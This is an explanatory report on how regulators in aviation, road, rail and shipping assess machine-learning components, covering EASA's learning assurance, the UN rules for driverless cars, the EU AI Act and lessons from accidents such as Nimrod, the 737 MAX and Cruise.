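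The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) told Asian and Pacific regulators in a September 2026 status paper that engineers may be unable to describe a learned model's behaviour fully by breaking down requirements (EASA, 2026). In *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*, Werner (2025) calls the older certification framework unsuitable for AI-based systems. EASA addresses this with learning assurance, a set of objectives for the data and training as well as the code. The agency said in draft guidance in 2021 that the main challenge was to guarantee that a model trained on samples would perform adequately on unseen data, according to Aviation Today's *EASA Awaits Industry Feedback* (2021).

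### Learning assurance, step by step

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from system requirements to code, and the right side runs back up through tests of increasingly large parts. *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024), an EU-funded study carried out for EASA, describes how learning assurance turns the V into a W by adding strokes for data management, training and checks on both. Conventional methods still apply to the system around the model.

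Developers start by defining the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed and approved to work. For a flood model, they might define it by rainfall, river gradient, basin size and snow cover. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner (2026) calls the domain a key part of the developer's argument because it guides how they select, collect and prepare the data.

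It can also show how much data is missing. If the developers divide each of the four conditions into five bands, there are 5⁴ = 625 combinations. The railway has records of 300 floods, so at least 325 combinations have no recorded flood. Adding a fifth condition with five bands, such as the state of the drains, would raise the total to 3,125 and leave at least 2,825 empty. Some of these combinations never occur, but someone has to justify leaving them out.

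No single number shows whether a dataset is complete enough. Galibert and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness, reviewed over 80 references and tried the most suitable methods on aviation tasks. The methods helped to structure an assessment, but none could isolate even a few of the factors, and all needed expert interpretation. An auditor should therefore expect a reasoned argument about the data and be suspicious of a completeness score on its own.

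The developers then separate the training data from the final test data. A random split is not always good enough. If one storm flooded three sites and two of those records went into training, the third would be an easy test. Keeping all the records from a storm in the same set avoids this. The people who verify the data and the training should be independent of those who did the work.

Testing a model only on data kept separate leaves less evidence for the test. If the railway holds back 50 of its 300 floods and the model detects all 50, the railway can be 95% confident only that the model misses no more than about one flood in 17.

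Developers can also calculate a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse a model may do on new data. In one simple version, which applies to test data the model has never seen, the true error rate exceeds the measured rate by no more than

√(ln 20 ÷ 2n)

with 95% confidence, where n is the number of test cases. With 300 cases the margin is 7 percentage points. Reducing it to a tenth of a point takes about 1.5 million cases. A clean record supports a tighter claim, as the sample-size rule shows, but both calculations assume that future cases resemble the test cases. Galibert and colleagues warn that developers often misunderstand these bounds, and that some measures based on the size of a model's parameters give better values to models that generalise worse.

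The next checks cover the trained model, including its response to noise, damaged inputs and rare conditions. These checks have to continue after installation, because the version in the aircraft may differ from the one the developers trained. Engineers often round the model's parameters so that it runs on a smaller computer. Testing only the original model would miss any resulting changes in its predictions.

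After approval, the operator has to watch for declining performance and for inputs that drift away from the training data. For example, if new housing makes rain run off a hillside faster, the river will no longer behave as it did in the training data, even though the model is unchanged.

Learning assurance still leaves developers to choose many of the methods. Werner (2026) notes that EASA sets objectives but no regulatory guidance covers the tools for meeting them. Some applications in *MLEAP* also had performance goals far below the strictest safety targets. One goal was to find 95% of the damage on an aircraft's surface, and another was to transcribe air traffic instructions with no more than 10% of the words wrong. That performance could be enough for an assistant whose work someone checks, but not for a system that acts alone.

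### The European aviation documents

EASA sorts AI applications by how much they leave to people. At Level 1, AI assists a person. At Level 2, it makes some decisions or takes some actions under human supervision, and at Level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention. If the railway followed this scheme, a flood model that advises a controller would be Level 1, and one that slows trains under a controller's supervision would be Level 2.

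| Document | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024 as guidance, with no binding force | Machine learning at Levels 1 and 2 |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposed on 10 November 2025 | Assurance, human factors and ethics for data-driven AI at Levels 1 and 2 |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Published on 3 June 2026; comments closed on 12 August | Adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI |
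| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Joint standard from EUROCAE and the engineering body SAE International; EASA described it as work in progress in 2024 | A process for developing aviation products that use machine learning |

Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 sets out a general framework, and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to build it into the rules for particular parts of aviation. Proposed Issue 03 is the last concept paper in EASA's current plan. EASA says its new material on Level 3 includes operations in which the human user is elsewhere or absent.

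ED-324 / ARP6983 is meant to supply more of the detailed process. EASA's September 2026 status paper does not name it as an accepted way to comply. Engineers can already use Issue 02 to prepare for approval, but EASA states that following it does not guarantee approval.

EASA's summaries of NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 03 don't mention a separate requirement for ensembles. Applying learning assurance or ED-324 / ARP6983 to each model doesn't measure how often the models fail together, so developers have to provide that evidence through the safety assessment of the whole system.

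Bought-in models are harder to fit into this process. Under Issue 02, a developer who reuses a trained model should check that its purpose, operational design domain and performance suit the new system, and that it has enough documentation. The summaries of the two newer EASA documents describe no special treatment for such models. A process standard such as ED-324 / ARP6983 is also difficult to apply after a model has been built, because a supplier can't recreate decisions it never recorded. If the supplier kept good records but won't show them to its customer, it could show them only to the authority.

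The status paper suggests that an AI tool aviation companies use in their own work may need no separate approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If staff rely on the output without that check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. For example, an airline could check a suggested route for errors in distance and fuel, but it can't fully verify the storm forecast behind the route before the flight, so it would need evidence about the forecasting model.

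The general duties on how developers select, label and protect data, and show that they are representative, also cover third-party data, and EASA's summaries set out no exemption for them. Aviation's standards for navigation databases already require suppliers to document their processing, but complying with them doesn't show whether a dataset of past storms is suitable for training. EASA suggests that authorities ask early what documents, test evidence and audit access they need, which parts they can review directly, and which need independent assessment.

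### The United Nations rules for driverless cars

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum in Geneva voted for two sets of rules for automated driving systems, with the same safety requirements but different legal effects. More than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement took part in one vote and unanimously backed what is now UN Regulation 185. A car approved in one of these countries can be sold in the others without further controls, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

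The United States, Canada and China belong only to a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. The US and China had about 8,000 robotaxis between them in 2025. All three countries were among 13 that voted to add Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) to the agreement. According to *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, each country is expected to start its own process to put GTR 26 into national law, but it can decline if it gives its reasons in writing.

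Regulation 185 is not yet law. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. It will be considered adopted unless at least 13 of the 62 parties (more than a fifth) object by the end of January 2027.

Both sets of rules require the manufacturer to run a safety management system, which is how the organisation finds, controls and follows up hazards from design until the cars leave service. It covers, for example, who can stop a software release and how reports from the road reach the engineers. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an account of the draft GTR by the law firm Sidley, reports that the draft calls for periodic internal and external audits by independent people.

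The manufacturer also writes a safety case for the driving system. It has to show that the car can perform the whole driving task in its operational design domain without unreasonable risk. The case must cover ordinary traffic, critical situations and failures of the system itself. Because it assesses whether the car as a whole drives safely, it can include combinations of models and bought-in parts. It doesn't by itself show which part caused a failure.

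The minimum standard for automated driving systems is a competent and careful human driver. Officials discussed guidance in 2026 that would let manufacturers explain how they apply this standard and would not presume that any one method is better, according to the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

Whether a car passes could depend on how its manufacturer models a careful human driver. Suppose one manufacturer assumes that this driver reacts in 0.75 seconds and another assumes 1.5. At 50 km/h, the two drivers would travel about 10 and 21 metres before braking. A car that travels 15 metres before braking would fail the first comparison and pass the second. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that the human benchmark is a good general concept but insufficient without objective criteria.

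### What an assessor can see and repeat

The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in a session report on GlobalAutoRegs that the UN rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks. An assessor can audit the organisation, examine the safety case and run confirmatory tests without inspecting the driving model.

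Manufacturers test in simulations, on tracks and on public roads. Simulations can run millions of dangerous encounters that nobody could safely arrange with real cars, so the rules require evidence that the simulation is credible. Suppose a simulated car travelling at 50 km/h brakes at 4 metres per second squared and stops in 24.1 metres. If the real car brakes at only 3.5 metres per second squared on a wet road, it needs 27.6 metres, and it would hit any pedestrian the simulated car stopped less than 3.5 metres short of. Engineers therefore have to compare simulated and real results under the conditions in which the safety case uses the simulation.

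| Evidence | What an assessor can repeat | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Follow a past hazard or software change through the company's records | Whether good procedures produced a safe car |
| Simulation | Run the same scenario or a variation | Whether the simulator matches the road |
| Track test | Set up the same manoeuvre | Whether a few arranged encounters represent traffic |
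| Public-road test | Drive on the same road, but not in identical traffic | Whether the original result was typical |

A guidance document for both sets of rules, still in preparation, went to the forum's November 2026 session for discussion, with a vote expected in March 2027. Several proposals for it concern how far an assessor can depart from the manufacturer's own tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises one from the European Commission, under which the assessor could choose scenarios using the system description, the safety concept and the claims in the safety case. It would also allow confirmatory tests to use simulation and to take place inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain.

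According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE International proposed that assessors could identify situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence and request further tests. Assessors could also vary the starting conditions to check that the manufacturer's results were representative. A related proposal describes using confirmatory tests to check the accuracy of the manufacturer's testing, but GlobalAutoRegs notes an exception for road tests, which nobody can replicate precisely.

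A small random sample of repeated tests could easily miss a few misreported scenarios. Assessors should therefore choose many tests to target specific concerns, such as a weak point in the safety case, and choose others at random so that the manufacturer can't predict the whole set.

An assessor who repeats a test in the manufacturer's simulator also repeats the simulator's errors. If the simulator gives wet roads too much grip, the assessor will get the same wrong answer as the manufacturer. The matching results then confirm that the manufacturer reported its simulation honestly, but not that the real car behaves the same way. A few track tests in the wet would be more informative than many more simulated ones.

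Another proposal, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), covers cases where an assessor's test appears to reveal a fault. The manufacturer repeats the test and must develop a remedy if it gets the same result. Otherwise, the two sides discuss the difference and agree what to do next. This is sensible when the assessor may have made a mistake, but an authority needs to be able to withhold approval until somebody explains the discrepancy.

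Mutual recognition also requires countries to trust each other's approvals. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether a provision on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to countries that accept an approval from elsewhere. Britain's representative replied that it applied only to the authority granting the approval, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Cars could therefore enter a country whose experts have never examined the safety case.

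### Records, incidents and updates

The cars must store safety-relevant data. A May 2026 amendment to the draft GTR specified images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. At a motorway speed of about 30 metres a second, the images would cover the last 210 metres the car travelled before the event. They could show whether a pedestrian was visible, but explaining why the software failed to brake would also require other records.

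Manufacturers also have to notify authorities promptly of critical occurrences, send short-term reports on serious events and report wider trends periodically. Consumer Reports supports this structure but also asks for the number of miles driven, whether the car was outside its operational design domain and whether remote staff were involved. Mileage is needed to compare crash rates, since five crashes in 100,000 miles is a rate 100 times higher than five in 10 million.

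Software updates require new evidence. According to a separate UN document on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, regulated safety systems do not keep learning on the road. Retraining produces a new version, which the manufacturer has to validate, verify and have assessed again before a controlled update. An auditor can therefore assess a fixed version, but needs to know which evidence from the old version still applies.

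Responsibility is harder to assign when one company makes the driving system and another builds the car. In October 2026, Britain submitted a paper on approving a driving system as a separate technical unit. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this approach would divide responsibility between the supplier and others. A supplier could then show confidential evidence to an authority without giving it to every carmaker. But someone would still have to test the system in each vehicle, because brakes, sensor positions and blind spots differ.

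### Railways and ships

Railways in Europe and Britain use independent safety assessment for changes that could significantly affect safety. Under a common method for risk assessment, the company proposing the change identifies the hazards and shows how it will control them. It can follow an accepted code of practice, compare the system with a similar one already in use, or estimate the risk directly. A separate assessment body checks the work and reports on it.

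A learned component is hard to assess under all three options. Few codes of practice cover such components, and two models with the same purpose may behave differently after training on different data. A direct estimate needs a failure rate, and demonstrating one for floods on the invented railway could take 150 years of records. The company also first judges for itself whether a change is significant, so a new flood-warning model could avoid full assessment if managers treated it as advice.

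Railway software standards were developed for programs with specified behaviour. EN 50128, the European standard that EN 50716 replaced in 2023, advised against using AI for fault correction at every safety integrity level from SIL 1 to SIL 4. A railway can keep a learned model outside the safety-critical part and use a conventional monitor to enforce the speed limit. The assessor can then concentrate on the monitor, but has to confirm that the monitor covers the floods the model might miss. The assessor's independence is not enough to ensure a thorough review, as the independent assessor of the Cambrian Coast line's signalling closed a query without the full assessment it had requested.

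The state whose flag a ship flies is responsible for approving it and often delegates inspections to a classification society, a private body that sets technical rules and surveys ships. International law lets the state accept an unusual design if it is at least as effective as the required one. The International Maritime Organization scheduled a voluntary code for autonomous ships for adoption in May 2026 and planned a mandatory code to take effect in 2032. Both codes are closer to the road approach, since they set safety goals and leave much of the design to the applicant. Shipowners pay the classification societies that inspect their ships, so the societies need protection from commercial pressure.

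### How the EU AI Act reaches transport

The EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, requires EU lawmakers to take its technical requirements for high-risk systems into account when they write new rules under the existing safety laws for aircraft, cars, trains and marine equipment. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply directly to these products.

Chapter III, Section 2, the part that transport rules must take into account, includes two requirements that would help an auditor. Article 10 requires suitable training, validation and test data, along with records of where the data came from and how it was prepared. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically.

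Transport law does not have to adopt some useful duties because they are in the next section of the Act. One is to keep logs for at least six months. Another requires a written agreement in which a component supplier promises the information and technical access that the maker of a high-risk system needs. Anyone who buys a closed model for a train should therefore put both duties in the contract instead of relying on the Act.

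Article 108 of the AI Act links the Act to aviation law, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response. The Act's data and logging duties will bind aviation companies only once EASA's proposals lead to final rules for their part of the industry. For fully automated vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already requires safety management, credible simulations and in-service reporting, independently of the AI Act.

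The Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply to listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027, but these dates have moved. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since entered into force, according to a headline on the website of ERTICO, a European transport-technology partnership. Timetables written before that law are unreliable. Neither set of dates is a deadline for EASA or other transport bodies to finish their own rules.

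The Act can apply directly to software that isn't part of a vehicle. Its list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management of road traffic, but not rail traffic. Data and logging requirements could therefore apply directly to a flood model used to close roads, but might not apply under that category if the same model were used to slow trains.

### Paperwork, dependence and learning from accidents

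A safety case can replace the evidence it is supposed to organise. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft with a recently completed safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the contractor had left more than 40% of the hazards open, and that those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. An independent adviser also failed to stop the process.

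Consumer Reports fears a similar result for driverless cars if nobody independent reviews the manufacturer's claims. It still sees value in requiring both a safety management system and a safety case, because together they help keep safety claims current as the software changes. As a partial remedy, *Assessing a Safety Case* (2026) sets out a way to assess the support for each claim separately, including whether the company has a sound procedure for producing the evidence. This makes an assessor more likely to notice when a neat argument depends on a missing test.

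The process-based approach can also produce empty paperwork, because a company may complete every learning-assurance objective and still train its model on the wrong flood events. In both industries, the assessor should select the few most important claims and trace each one back to the original data, including results that count against it.

The length of a safety case can also make it hard to inspect. HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), a British proposal for low-speed automated vehicles, would give the regulator a safety case report instead of the full case, because the full case might be impractical to scrutinise. This is a reasonable starting point only if the regulator can demand anything behind the report, since otherwise the manufacturer decides which problems the regulator sees.

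Even a strong aviation regulator can miss something the manufacturer knows. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing changed the MCAS software so that it could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The US Transportation Department's inspector general later found that key FAA certification engineers had not known about the change. The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own staff.

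Companies' reports on systems in service can also leave out important facts. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors company, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company later paid a $1.5 million penalty. Recorded data made it possible to establish what happened, and the incident shows why regulators need access to the recordings and not just the company's description of them.

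An authority has to depend on the manufacturer to some extent, because the manufacturer has more engineers, more data and years of experience with its own system. An authority that tried to duplicate all of that would approve very little. Confirmatory tests, unannounced questions and penalties for omissions are a better use of its limited effort, but they only work if it employs people who can recognise an implausible answer.

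A more basic objection to monitoring systems in service is that a fault may harm the public before anyone discovers it. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive 50,000 miles a year and share a fault that kills someone once every 100 million miles. On average, the first death would occur after two years, and by then the company might have sold many more cars with the same software.

Manufacturers can look for earlier signs, such as hard braking, near misses and journeys outside the operational design domain. The draft guidance for the UN rules includes safety performance indicators to track them, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*. Waymo's recall after its cars entered closed work zones shows that this can work, since the incidents had caused no collisions. But indicators help only with faults that leave traces before they hurt someone, and a car that can't detect one rare kind of obstacle may show no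 sign of the fault until it meets one.

Aviation tries harder to find such faults before service, and its record with conventional software is good evidence for that approach. The record is weaker evidence for learned models, which have no comparable history and can't provide the line-by-line trace that much of aviation's record depended on. Both industries therefore need to monitor systems in service. An authority can reduce harm by starting with a small fleet in easy conditions and requiring new evidence before each expansion, so that a hidden fault has fewer chances to injure people before someone finds it.
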